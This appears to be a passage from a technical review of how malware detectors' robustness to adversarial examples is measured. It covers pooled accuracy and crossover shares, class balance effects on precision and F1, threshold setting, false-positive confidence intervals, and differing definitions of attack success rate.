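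On clean files, the undefended detector is almost 13 percentage points more accurate than the dimensionality-reduction detector and 42 points more accurate than the distillation detector. In the pooled set, it is 32 points less accurate than the dimensionality-reduction detector, slightly less accurate than the distillation detector, and far less accurate than the hypothetical detector that ignores its input.

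A program that labels every file as malware would be 80.8% accurate on the pooled set, because that share of the files is malware, adversarial or not. Only two of the five detectors do better. An accuracy of 80% on such a set therefore doesn't show that a detector can tell malware from benign software.

The pooled figures also don't show what kind of mistakes the detectors make. The undefended detector and the one defended by distillation have similar scores, 54.5% and 54.8%, but the first raises about 183 false alarms on the 5,090 benign files and the second about 2,900. Distillation makes up for its extra false alarms by catching more of the adversarial examples, which are the largest partition.

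Feature squeezing's place in the pooled ranking depends on how one figure is read. If the misplaced 43.8% is the share of malware that the detector missed, then it flagged 56.2%, and its pooled accuracy is also 56.2%. It would then rank third among the five detectors instead of last. The uncertainty about adversarial training matters much less, because replacing 99.5% with 99.8% changes its pooled accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

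Adversarial training ranks first in both columns, though its training set reused some of the test malware, which may inflate its scores. It is more accurate than each of the other four real detectors on both clean files and adversarial examples, so it is also more accurate on every mixture of the two. Changing the share of adversarial examples can change the ranking of two detectors only when one is better on clean files and the other is better on adversarial examples.

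### The share at which two detectors change places

Suppose detector 1 has the higher clean accuracy, by Δ*C* = *C*₁ − *C*₂, and detector 2 has the higher detection rate on adversarial examples, by Δ*R* = *R*₂ − *R*₁. Their pooled accuracies are equal when detector 1's advantage on the clean files exactly offsets its disadvantage on the others:

(1 − *a*)Δ*C* = *a*Δ*R*.

Solving for *a* gives the crossover share:

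*a** = Δ*C* / (Δ*C* + Δ*R*).

Detector 1 is more accurate when the share of adversarial examples is below *a**, and detector 2 is more accurate when it is above. Samsinger and colleagues arrive at the same expression, and advise against defending a classifier if the attacker can alter no more than this share of its inputs.

If detector 1 has no defence and detector 2 uses dimensionality reduction, Δ*C* is 12.7 percentage points and Δ*R* is 60.9. The crossover share is 12.7 / 73.6, or about 17%. The undefended detector would therefore rank higher on a test set with 10% adversarial examples but lower on one with 25%.

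Against distillation, Δ*C* is 42.1 points and Δ*R* is 27.3, so the crossover comes when about 61% of the test set is adversarial. The actual share is slightly higher. Distillation leads by about 71 correct verdicts out of 26,560, and the undefended detector would have led if the researchers had left out 261 of their 16,218 adversarial examples. This did not matter for their study, because they never ranked the detectors by pooled accuracy. A study that did so could reverse its conclusion by removing fewer than 2% of its adversarial examples.

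Each crossover share also depends on the mix of benign files and malware in the clean set, because clean accuracy is an average over both. The 17% applies to a clean set split almost equally between the two. If 99% of the clean files were benign, the crossover would move to 32%, because dimensionality reduction wrongly flags a third of benign files.

It matters, too, whether the altered files join their seeds in the test set or replace them. In the calculations so far they are additional files, so benign files shrink from 49% of the clean set to 19% of the pooled one. Now let altered files replace malware one for one, so that the benign share *b* stays fixed, and let *q* be the fraction of the malware that has an altered version in its place. With TNR for the share of benign files passed, the accuracy becomes

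*A* = *b* × TNR + (1 − *b*)[(1 − *q*) × TPR + *qR*].

With the benign share fixed at 49%, dimensionality reduction overtakes the undefended detector when 43% of the malware is altered, which is 22% of the whole test set rather than 17%. Distillation never overtakes the undefended detector. Even when every malware sample is altered, it scores 50.4% and the undefended detector scores 62.9%. Distillation's narrow lead in the pooled set therefore depends on benign files being a small minority of that set.

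### Which share a ranking assumes

Each column of the accuracy table ranks the detectors correctly for only one setting. The first applies where nobody alters malware to evade the detector, and the second where 61% of all incoming files are adversarial examples. The 61% results from how many adversarial examples Huang and colleagues had made and how many files they put in each set, and they do not offer it as an estimate.

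Composing a test set means choosing a share of adversarial examples, which is zero in a clean set and half in an even split. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), which tests defences for image classifiers, assumes that half of all queries are adversarial, but describes the real probability as specific to each environment.

Its results also show that the weighted average holds only if *C* and *R* stay the same as *a* changes. Some of its defences keep track of earlier queries and adapt to them. When the adversarial share fell from 50% to zero without retraining, their accuracy on clean images fell by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. *C* and *R* do stay the same for a detector that judges every file by itself at a fixed threshold, but not for one that learns from incoming traffic.

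### The case for a pooled figure

Pooled accuracy can help readers choose a single detector. That choice requires weighing performance on ordinary files against resistance to attack, and a stated adversarial share makes the weighting explicit. If the test set's adversarial share matches that of real traffic and all errors are equally harmful, the detector with the higher pooled accuracy will do less harm. Separate rates leave readers to do the weighing themselves, perhaps less carefully.

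Samsinger and colleagues argue this using published results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. In one example, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the defended model was the better choice only when more than about 17% of the images were adversarial. The match with the first McAfee crossover is a coincidence. Another example compared an undefended model with several defended ones. The undefended model was best when up to about 10% of the images were adversarial, one defended model was best from there to about 30%, and a second was best above that. Two other defended models were not the best at any share. Results at 0% or 100% alone would not show these changes in ranking.

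*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reaches a similar result with simpler assumptions. It assumes that every attack defeats the normal model and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on everything else. In the notation used here, the normal model has *R* = 0 and the robust one has *R* = *C*. If the normal model has accuracy *C* and the robust model's accuracy is lower by *z*, their overall accuracy is equal when *z* = *aC*. For a normal model with 95% accuracy and an adversarial share of 1%, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to match it, a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points.

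Both calculations treat all errors as equally costly. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an error on an attack may cost far more than an ordinary one, possibly by orders of magnitude. If it costs *w* times as much, the crossover share becomes

*a** = Δ*C* / (Δ*C* + *w*Δ*R*).

With *w* = 10, dimensionality reduction would overtake the undefended McAfee detector at an adversarial share of about 2% instead of 17%. A low adversarial share alone therefore does not determine which detector is better. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises reporting clean accuracy separately and notes that any loss of it may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and errors on them also do little harm.

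### How little is known about the real share

An obvious objection to pooling is that the person choosing a detector rarely knows the adversarial share. Samsinger and colleagues, who recommend the pooled measure, acknowledge that in practice neither attacker nor defender knows how many inputs the attacker can influence. In one illustration they use 45%, which they call very high, and they suggest that a realistic figure could be as low as 1%. At 1%, the undefended McAfee detector would score 91.7% and dimensionality reduction 79.7%.

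Their model does say something about what determines the share. An attack is worthwhile when its success rate exceeds a threshold that depends on the attacker's costs and rewards:

(cost per attack + penalty for failure) / (reward for success + penalty for failure).

If attacks take little money or effort and failures go unpunished, this threshold is close to zero. A rational attacker will then alter every input they can, so the adversarial share equals the share of inputs that attackers control. For malware, this suggests that the share of malicious files is an upper limit, because attackers have no reason to disguise benign files. If 99% of scanned files are benign, adversarial examples can make up at most 1% of the total, even if every malware author uses them.

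The threshold also means the share may depend on the detector. If a defence makes most attacks fail, attackers could decide they are not worth attempting. Two detectors in the same company would then face different shares of adversarial examples, and a comparison at one common share would use the wrong share for at least one of them.

There is little evidence from real attacks. Raff and colleagues reviewed published cases of supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and found that many took place only in academic settings or had an easier alternative. Malware authors, for instance, can use ordinary packing tools instead of machine learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of real attackers using a model's gradients to evade detection. Many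 research attacks rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. The paper describes simple changes made without knowledge of the model as more practical.

These findings support a low share of the kind of adversarial example that researchers usually make. Evasion can still be common when that share is near zero, because malware packed by its own author counts as unmodified.

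Antivirus products are also more exposed than most models, because anyone can install one and study it. Raff and colleagues describe outside researchers who studied Cylance this way, found they could get malicious files past its machine-learning detector, and disclosed the problem to the company. Raff and colleagues generally advise against building robust models, but in this case they regard robust machine learning as one of the few workable remedies.

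A company can estimate an upper limit on the share of adversarial examples among the files it scans. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions against careful labels. If such an audit of 300 files finds no adversarial examples, the share is below 1% with 95% confidence. A much rougher estimate is often enough, since the choice between two detectors depends only on whether the share is above or below the crossover. Finding none in 16 files is enough to rule out a share as high as 17% with about the same confidence. However, auditors have to recognise adversarial examples, usually without the original file for comparison, and attackers may change their behaviour after the audit.

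### Comparing detectors without choosing a share

Each detector's accuracy changes linearly with the share of adversarial examples, so a tester can plot the lines for all shares and let readers choose the share. *Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006) describes a similar method, cost curves, which Holte developed with Chris Drummond for a closely related problem. The horizontal axis is an unknown quantity that combines the ratio of the two classes with the costs of the two kinds of error. The vertical axis shows expected cost, and each classifier is again a straight line. In Holte's example, on credit-screening data, the lines for a full decision tree and a tree with a single test cross at about 0.45 on the horizontal axis, and each tree is better on one side of that point. The method also gives confidence intervals for the difference in expected cost, so a tester can report the range over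 which one classifier is significantly better.

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) uses the term lower envelope for the lowest cost available at each point of such a plot. When the vertical axis shows accuracy, the corresponding line follows the highest accuracy. For the McAfee detectors, adversarial training is the most accurate option up to an adversarial share of 86%, and flagging every file is more accurate above that. If adversarial training is left out of the comparison, the undefended detector is best up to 17%, dimensionality reduction is best from 17% to 77%, and flagging every file is best above 77%. Distillation is never the most accurate option, because flagging every file beats it at every share. It overtakes the undefended detector at 61%, but at that share dimensionality reduction is about 32 points ahead of both.

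Averaging the pooled accuracy over all shares of adversarial examples from 0 to 1 can favor a detector that is worse at a specific share. The average is (*C* + *R*) / 2, which equals the accuracy at a share of 50%. It is 61.3% for the undefended detector and 85.4% for dimensionality reduction, so a company with a share of 1% that relied on it would choose dimensionality reduction, even though the undefended detector is more accurate at that share. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* argues against a similar practice, in which researchers who do not know the class balance or error costs choose the classifier with the best average over an entire curve. That classifier may not be the best one for specific conditions.

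In their 2026 benchmark, Ponte and colleagues report separate scores for clean performance and robustness. The default ranking averages these with two other measures, giving all four equal weight. That weighting reflects a judgement about how much attacks matter, but users can change it on a dashboard.

Holte points out that cost curves do not handle changes within a class. Such changes should be expected with adversarial examples, because *R* depends on the attack. Huang and colleagues tested the undefended detector against several attacks. It flagged 9.9% of the altered malware when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and 69.5% when the attacker knew which function calls were features but not how the detector converted them into numbers. With the adversarial share held at 61%, the same detector's pooled accuracy would be 42.0% at the first rate and 78.4% at the second.

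## Class balance, thresholds and the choice of metric

Accuracy can stay high while a detector gets much worse at catching malware. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained and tested the Android detector Drebin on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps. When they took the malware from Google Play instead of Chinese app markets, the TPR fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.0%. Accuracy fell less because benign apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one. Arp and colleagues also reviewed 30 papers on machine learning in security and found unsuitable performance measures in more than half.

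Many studies therefore report precision and F1, but these depend on the composition of the test set too.

### Precision and F1 at different malware shares

Unlike the TPR and FPR, precision depends on how many files of each kind the test set holds. If π is the share of malware in the test set, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, so it changes whenever precision does. The table applies the formula to two of the McAfee detectors from the previous section. The undefended detector has a TPR of 88.3% and an FPR of 3.6%, and the one with dimensionality reduction has a TPR of 91.4% and an FPR of 32.6%.

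| Malware share | Precision, no defence | Precision, dimensionality reduction | F1, no defence | F1, dimensionality reduction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 73% | 24% | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 96% | 74% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 96% | 0.936 | 0.937 |

When malware makes up 10% of the files, three out of four alarms from the dimensionality-reduction detector are false. At 90%, its F1 is slightly higher than the undefended detector's because there are few benign files for it to flag by mistake.

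Adding adversarial examples to a test set cannot lower precision, because they are all malware. Flagging one is always correct, and missed malware is not part of the precision formula. When the 16,218 adversarial examples are added to the McAfee clean set, the undefended detector's precision rises from 96.2% to 98.1%, even though it misses 70% of them. These misses lower its detection rate over all malicious files from 88.3% to 44.6% and its F1 from 0.92 to 0.61.

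### The TESSERACT experiments

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "spatial bias" for unrealistic assumptions about the ratio of benign files to malware in the data. Temporal bias comes from splitting training and test data in a way that gives the detector information from the future or creates some other impossible situation. The paper studied both biases with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, of which 26,387, or about 10%, were malware.

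In the main experiment on spatial bias, the researchers trained each detector on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from later years. They then randomly removed benign apps from the test set until the share of malware rose from 10% to 90%. The malware stayed the same, so the TPR did too. Precision rose because fewer benign apps remained to cause false alarms, and F1 rose with it.

| Study | Detector | Malware in training set | F1, 10% malware in test set | F1, 90% malware in test set |
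|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | Drebin | 10% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 2018 | Drebin | 90% | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 2018 | MaMaDroid | 10% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 2018 | MaMaDroid | 90% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 2024 | Drebin | 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2024 | Drebin | 90% | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 2024 | DeepDrebin | 10% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 2024 | DeepDrebin | 90% | 0.39 | 0.84 |

MaMaDroid models which functions in an app call which others, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses Drebin's features. Among the detectors trained on 90% malware in 2018, Drebin performs much better than MaMaDroid on the realistic test set and slightly worse on the unrealistic one.

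The rise in F1 from 0.45 to 0.94 does not require a change in the detector. Solving the F1 formula for both scores gives a TPR of about 91% and an FPR of about 24%, and a single detector with those rates would produce both. The detectors trained on 10% malware gain much less from the easier test set because they already raise few false alarms. Missed malware lowers their F1, and removing benign apps does not reduce the amount of malware they miss.

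The malware share of the training set works rather like a threshold. Over four years of test data, Drebin raised 3,201 false alarms and missed 13,251 malicious apps when malware made up about 10% of its training data. At 95% it raised 48,891 false alarms and missed 5,878. Kan and colleagues therefore let developers choose the training share freely, but not the test share. Their three rules for a realistic evaluation are:

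- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Within each period of the test set, such as a month, the benign files and the malware must come from the same time window. Otherwise a detector can tell them apart by their age.
- The malware share of the test set must be as close as possible to the share in real use.

The first two rules matter as much as the third. In ten-fold cross-validation, the tester splits the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine, so the training data usually includes relatives of the malware in the test data. With 10% malware throughout, Drebin's F1 on the larger dataset was 0.85 in cross-validation and 0.47 when the training data predated the test data.

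Since performance decays over time, the researchers also introduced area under time (AUT), which is essentially the average of a metric over the months of the test period. Drebin and DeepDrebin had nearly equal AUTs over 48 months, at 0.50 and 0.49. Over the first 24 months, DeepDrebin was ahead, by 0.64 to 0.61.

### What a realistic share leaves open

The third rule requires an estimate of how common malware is. Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10%, a rough average of estimates that ranged from 6% to 18.8% of Android apps. Over that range, the precision of the undefended McAfee detector would rise from 61% to 85%.

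For Windows programs, Kan and colleagues found no good estimate of the share of malware, so they kept the ratio in the EMBER data they used, which was 37% malware. The true share could be much lower. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) cites a ratio of 80 benign files to each malicious one on a network. At that ratio, the EMBER2024 detector would have a precision of 54% at an FPR of 1%, down from 99% on the balanced test set.

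To calculate precision at a realistic malware share, anyone with the TPR and FPR can put their own value of π into the precision formula instead of discarding files. On average, the result matches what randomly removing benign files would give. It also keeps the statistical strength of the full test set, because the TPR and FPR are measured on all the files.

F1 scores from different datasets are not comparable, even when the malware share is the same. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) tested five detectors on two Android datasets that both follow the three rules and cover the same years. Drebin's average yearly AUT was 0.88 on one dataset and 0.72 on the other. The datasets draw on different app markets and use different thresholds for labeling an app as malware. At least 15 antivirus engines must flag it in the easier dataset, and at least four in the harder one.

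The choice of year can also reverse the ranking of detectors within one dataset. On the harder dataset, the detector MalScan scored lower than Drebin in three of four yearly tests, with the widest gap at 0.42 against 0.75, but scored higher in the last, at 0.83 against 0.80. Chow and colleagues call this effect temporal luck and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several such splits.

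### Metrics that ignore the benign share

Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of benign files passed, so it gives the two classes equal weight whatever their sizes. *Uncertainty-Driven Hierarchical Sampling for Unbalanced Continual Malware Detection with Time-Series Update-Based Retrieval* (2025) uses it for Android data with about nine benign apps per malicious one. One simple neural network flagged 76.2% of the malware and passed 99.5% of the benign apps. Its accuracy at that ratio would be about 97%, but its balanced accuracy is 87.9%.

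Arp and colleagues recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between true labels and verdicts, when the malware share of a test set is inflated. But the MCC also depends on that share. For the undefended McAfee detector, it is 0.78 when 10% of the test set is malware, 0.85 at 50% and 0.63 at 90%.

The area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) also avoids the choice of threshold, because the curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The benign share does not affect the area, because the curve depends only on these two rates.

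The area does depend on which malicious files the tester includes. Let *b* now stand for the share of adversarial examples among the malicious files, rather than the benign share. The AUC compares a random malicious file with a random benign one, and the malicious file is adversarial with probability *b*, so

pooled AUC = (1 − *b*) × AUC on unmodified malware + *b* × AUC on adversarial examples.

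Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.99 on unmodified malware and 0.60 on adversarial examples (guessing would give 0.50). If adversarial examples make up 20% of the malicious files, the pooled AUC is 0.912. If they make up 50%, it is 0.795. Balanced accuracy changes in the same way if the tester calculates it over all malicious files together.

A small group of hard files can also have little effect on an average score. If all 6,315 EMBER2024 challenge files were added to the 303,000 ordinary malware files, they would make up 2% of the malware. The detector's AUC would fall only from 0.9969 to 0.9960, although its AUC on the challenge files alone is 0.9542.

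### Precision-recall curves and the low end of the ROC curve

Joyce and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) when malware is rare, and Arp and colleagues also favour precision and recall for rare events. But PR AUC depends on the malware share. Random scores give an expected PR AUC roughly equal to that share, which is 0.50 on the ordinary EMBER2024 test set and 0.02 on the challenge set. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of heart recordings, points out that a perfect ranking scores 1.0 at any share of positives, but that imperfect results from datasets with different shares are not comparable.

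McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that PR AUC is the better measure when one class is rare. They also show that PR AUC can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positive cases are more common. The ROC AUC of 0.9542 correctly describes how the EMBER2024 detector ranks the challenge files, but it averages over all false positive rates, including many that no user would accept.

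That weakness can be severe. Nguyen and colleagues tested an ensemble of decision trees and an ensemble of neural networks on a dataset from the security company Sophos, averaging the scores of the models in each ensemble. The trees had an AUC of 0.984 and the networks 0.998. With thresholds set for an FPR of 0.1%, the trees flagged 52.6% of the malware and the networks 94.4%. At a target FPR of 0.001%, the trees flagged 9.9% and the networks 80.2%.

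*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports that MalConv still had an AUC of 0.958 when the benign test programs came from a set of Microsoft build tools absent from the training data. But its TPR was zero at an FPR of 1% or below, because it gave 18% of those benign programs a score above 0.999. Arp and colleagues suggest calculating the area only up to the highest tolerable FPR, which would expose such a failure.

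The following table shows which results change when a tester alters the mix of files but keeps the same detector, threshold and kind of files in each partition.

| Metric | Changes with the benign share? | Changes with the adversarial share of malicious files? |
|---|---|---|
| TPR on unmodified malware | No | No |
| FPR | No | No |
| Detection rate on adversarial examples | No | No |
| Balanced accuracy, all malicious files together | No | Yes |
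| ROC AUC, all malicious files together | No | Yes |
| Accuracy, precision, F1, MCC, PR AUC | Yes | Yes |

### Setting the threshold on separate benign files

A change of threshold can be mistaken for a better detector. In *Don't Trust Us* (2026), one Android classifier had an accuracy of 83.0% at a standard threshold and 86.5% at a lower one. Its TPR rose from 65.7% to 84.2%, while its precision fell from 93.1% to 84.6%. Comparing two detectors therefore requires choosing their thresholds by the same rule, usually a shared target FPR.

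The tester should choose each threshold using benign files kept apart from the training and test data, then apply it unchanged to all three partitions and to each malware sample before and after the attack. Some commercial products return only a verdict, so a tester cannot set their thresholds this way.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, earlier malware studies either picked the threshold on the test set or did not explain how they picked it. Picking it on the test set requires information that nobody has when a detector goes into use, and it hides the difference between the target FPR and the FPR the detector actually reaches. Nguyen and colleagues compared thresholds picked on the test set with thresholds picked without it, and found relative errors of more than 30% in the TPR, which generally grew as the FPR fell.

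One argument for setting thresholds on the test set is that it puts all detectors at exactly the same FPR. *RS-Del* (2023), a study of robust malware detection, calibrates its detectors to an FPR of 0.5% to make them comparable, using the test set for some experiments and a separate validation set for others. *SLIFER* (2024) likewise compares detectors at a common FPR of 6.7%, the rate its own system had reached in validation. With frozen thresholds, detectors can end up at different FPRs. In the Sophos experiment, the decision trees reached 0.149% against a target of 0.1%, while the neural networks reached 0.097%.

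Nguyen and colleagues deal with the mismatch by subtracting a penalty from the TPR:

score = TPR − max(actual FPR − target FPR, 0) / target FPR.

The decision trees, with a TPR of 0.526, then score 0.033 because their FPR was 49% over the target. Whether that penalty is too harsh depends on how much harm false alarms do. Publishing the TPR with the actual FPR lets readers decide.

Testing with a frozen threshold also shows changes that are not visible in a ROC curve. Canale set a threshold for an FPR of 0.1% and measured 0.35% and 0.62% in two later months, although the ROC AUC stayed above 0.998. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) found that the actual FPR usually stayed close to its target. In one week, however, a model trained on adversarial examples reached an FPR of 22% against a target of 10%. Studies of adversarial training should therefore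 check the FPR of every model in every test period. Otherwise, readers may credit the training for extra detections that the model made only because it also flagged more benign files.

Mislabelled files can distort the calibration too. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) describes how fraud mislabelled as legitimate inflates the measured FPR, so that the tester sets the threshold higher than necessary and misses more fraud. The same would happen with malware. Suppose 20 of 10,000 files labelled benign are actually malicious, and these get the 20 highest scores. A tester who allows an FPR of 0.1%, or ten false alarms, will set the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. The detector will then flag none of the truly benign files and miss malware that it could have caught with a lower threshold.

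### What goes wrong with a threshold tuned on the pooled set

If the tester instead picks the threshold that gives the highest pooled accuracy, the number of false alarms worth accepting depends on the ratio of malicious to benign files in the test set. The McAfee pooled set has 5,090 benign files and 21,470 malicious ones, counting the adversarial examples. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch another 5% of the malicious files adds about 1,074 correct verdicts. Accuracy improves if this causes fewer than 1,074 new false alarms, which is 21% of the benign files.

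In a clean set with the same 5,252 unmodified malware files but nine times as many benign ones, detecting another 5% of the malware would catch only 263 more files. Changing the threshold to do so would reduce total errors only if it raised the FPR by less than 0.6 percentage points. The two sets would therefore lead to very different thresholds for the same detector, and a company that adopted the threshold from the pooled set could face an intolerable number of false alarms.

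Tuning the threshold on the pooled set also fits it to the adversarial examples meant to test the detector. If those examples cluster just below the old threshold, lowering it slightly will catch most of them. But an attacker facing the new threshold could keep altering the files until they scored below it, so the apparent gain in robustness may not last.

Comparing detectors at the same FPR also prevents a defence from looking better just because it raises more false alarms. The dimensionality-reduction detector caught three times as many adversarial examples as the undefended one, but raised nine times as many false alarms. Part of its lead could come from a looser threshold, and readers can't work out how much without the scores.

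### How many benign files a low FPR requires

If a detector raises five false alarms on 5,090 benign files, the size of the McAfee benign partition, its estimated FPR is 0.1%. But five is a small count, and another sample could easily have produced two or nine. The exact 95% confidence interval for the FPR runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%, so the upper bound is roughly seven times the lower. By comparison, a TPR of 88.3% on 5,252 malware files has an interval of only about 87.4% to 89.2%.

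Uncertainty in the FPR makes precision uncertain too. With a TPR of 88.3% and 80 benign files for each malicious one, precision is about 97% if the FPR is 0.03% and about 83% if it is 0.23%. Even zero false alarms in 5,090 files would only rule out, with 95% confidence, an FPR above about 0.06%.

Small samples also make it hard to rank detectors. If one detector raises five false alarms and another raises ten, all on different files, the difference may be luck. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

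Nguyen and colleagues propose that the size of the test set times the FPR should be at least 100. Only benign files can cause false alarms, so the rule should be applied to the number of benign files. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% then requires 100,000 benign files, and 100 false alarms among them would give a confidence interval of about 0.08% to 0.12%. By the same rule, 5,090 benign files are enough to measure FPRs down to about 2%, and the 303,000 in the EMBER2024 test set are enough for FPRs down to about 0.03%.

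Setting the threshold requires just as many files. When Nguyen and colleagues shrank their validation set, the errors in the TPR grew, and the lowest FPRs became impossible to estimate. They also aimed for 90% of the permitted FPR when setting thresholds, to leave a margin for differences between the validation and test files.

All these intervals are valid only if the benign files are independent and resemble those the detector will scan in use. If many of them come from one developer or one set of build tools, one shared trait that the detector misjudges can cause hundreds of false alarms, as happened with MalConv in Canale's experiment. Adding more files of the same kind would narrow the interval without making the estimate more reliable for other software.

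## Attack success rate and the malware it is computed on

Studies of adversarial malware often summarise an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), which is usually the share of samples flagged by the detector before the attack that it no longer flags afterwards. A detector with a low ASR can still be a poor one, because the rate leaves out all the malware that the detector missed before the attack. The robust detection rate includes that malware, since it is the share of all seed malware that the detector still flags after the attack.

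### How the two rates are related

Suppose a tester has *N* malware samples, of which the detector flags *N* × TPR. An attacker has no need to alter the rest, since they already get through. If the attack succeeds on a share ASR of the flagged samples, *N* × TPR × (1 − ASR) samples remain flagged. Dividing by *N* gives

robust detection rate = TPR × (1 − ASR).

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give the same formula for image classifiers, with accuracy on unaltered images in place of the TPR. They attack only images the classifier labels correctly, so their ASR excludes errors the classifier would have made anyway.

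The table applies the formula to two invented detectors and 1,000 malware samples.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged before the attack | 900 | 500 |
| Flagged after the attack | 450 | 400 |
| Newly evading samples | 450 | 100 |
| ASR (newly evading / flagged before) | 50% | 20% |
| Newly evading / all malware | 45% | 10% |
| All unflagged after the attack / all malware | 55% | 60% |
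| Robust detection rate | 45% | 40% |

Detector B keeps 80% of its detections and A keeps only half, so B looks better on ASR. But A still catches 50 more samples than B after the attack. A detector with the higher ASR has the higher robust detection rate whenever its advantage in TPR is large enough:

TPR(A) / TPR(B) > (1 − ASR(B)) / (1 − ASR(A)).

Here the left side is 1.8 and the right side is 1.6.

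In the extreme case, a detector that flags only one obvious sample out of 1,000, and still flags it after the attack, has an ASR of 0%. The robust detection rate, by contrast, cannot exceed the TPR if missed malware stays missed, so a robust detection rate of 45% implies a TPR of at least 45%. Both rates still need to be measured at the same FPR.

### One name for several calculations

Papers use different denominators for the attack success rate. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* defines its evasion rate as the number of successful adversarial samples divided by the total number of files submitted to the classifier. For detector A, this gives 45% instead of 50% if the tester submits all 1,000 malware samples, and 22.5% if the tester also submits 1,000 benign files.

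*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) attacks all 3,104 malicious samples in its Android test set and measures the share that evade detection within a given number of feature changes. Its method returns a sample unchanged if the detector already labels it benign. Malware that the detector already misses would therefore count as a successful attack with zero changes, and detector A's attack success rate would be 55%.

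An attack can look much stronger than it was if its success rate counts engines that had already missed the unaltered malware. In *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) report that their altered Android malware bypassed an average of 36.69 out of 60 antivirus engines, or 61%. The unaltered malware had already bypassed an average of 26.31, so the attack added about ten engines. Assuming that no engine flagged only the altered version, the attack succeeded against about 31% of the engines that had flagged the originals.

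For individual engines, Sun and colleagues compare the detection rates before and after the attack. The drop in percentage points equals TPR × ASR, so it favours weak detectors even more than ASR does. An engine that flags 20% of the original samples cannot fall by more than 20 points. To get a meaningful result, they excluded ten engines that flagged less than half of the seed malware. This removes the worst distortion, but an engine that starts at 55% still cannot fall as far as one that starts at 95%.

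Some studies also exclude samples on which the attack made no progress. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) reports success rates with and without them. The attack succeeded in 87.7% of all attempts in one setting and 69.9% in another. With those samples excluded, the rates were 97.2% and up to 97%, respectively. Excluding them hides most of the difference between the two settings and leaves out samples on which the detector withstood the attack.

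Studies can also differ in how they count successes, the numerator of the ASR. *RS-Del* ran each randomised attack five times per file and counted a success if any run evaded the detector. It used the usual denominator, the number of files initially flagged as malicious. An ASR from five tries should not be compared with one from a single try, even if both studies use the same malware.

When a detector can decline to give a verdict, its ASR depends on how those refusals are counted. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* includes detectors with a second model that sets suspicious inputs aside. An attack on them succeeds only if it gets past both models, so an altered file that is set aside counts as a failed attack. The detector could lower its ASR by setting aside more files, including benign ones, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends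 measuring how such refusals affect results on clean data.

### Nine configurations and two attacks

Even when ASR is defined the same way for every detector, each detector's ASR is computed on different files, because each detector flags different malware. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) deals with this by attacking only the common malware set, the samples that every compared detector flags before any attack.

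Li and colleagues started with AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that converts each program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. AdvDA adapts to changes in malware by training on older labelled files and a small number of newer ones, and learning to represent the two groups similarly. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial training could protect such a detector without reducing its ability to adapt.

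The older malware dated from March to May 2024 and the newer malware from July to December. Five times, the researchers retrained the detector with 500 files from one month and tested it on the next. In each test month, 35% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. The benign files had no collection dates, so the researchers treated benign software as unchanging. They used benign files from the older data to set thresholds for false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

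Li and colleagues used two attacks. PGD, a standard white-box attack from image recognition, changes the numbers in the image directly, up to a fixed limit per number. They ran it at two strengths, with a limit four times as large in the stronger version. PGD produces altered features but no working program. MalGuise, a black-box attack, uses only the detector's score and changes the program itself in ways intended to preserve its function.

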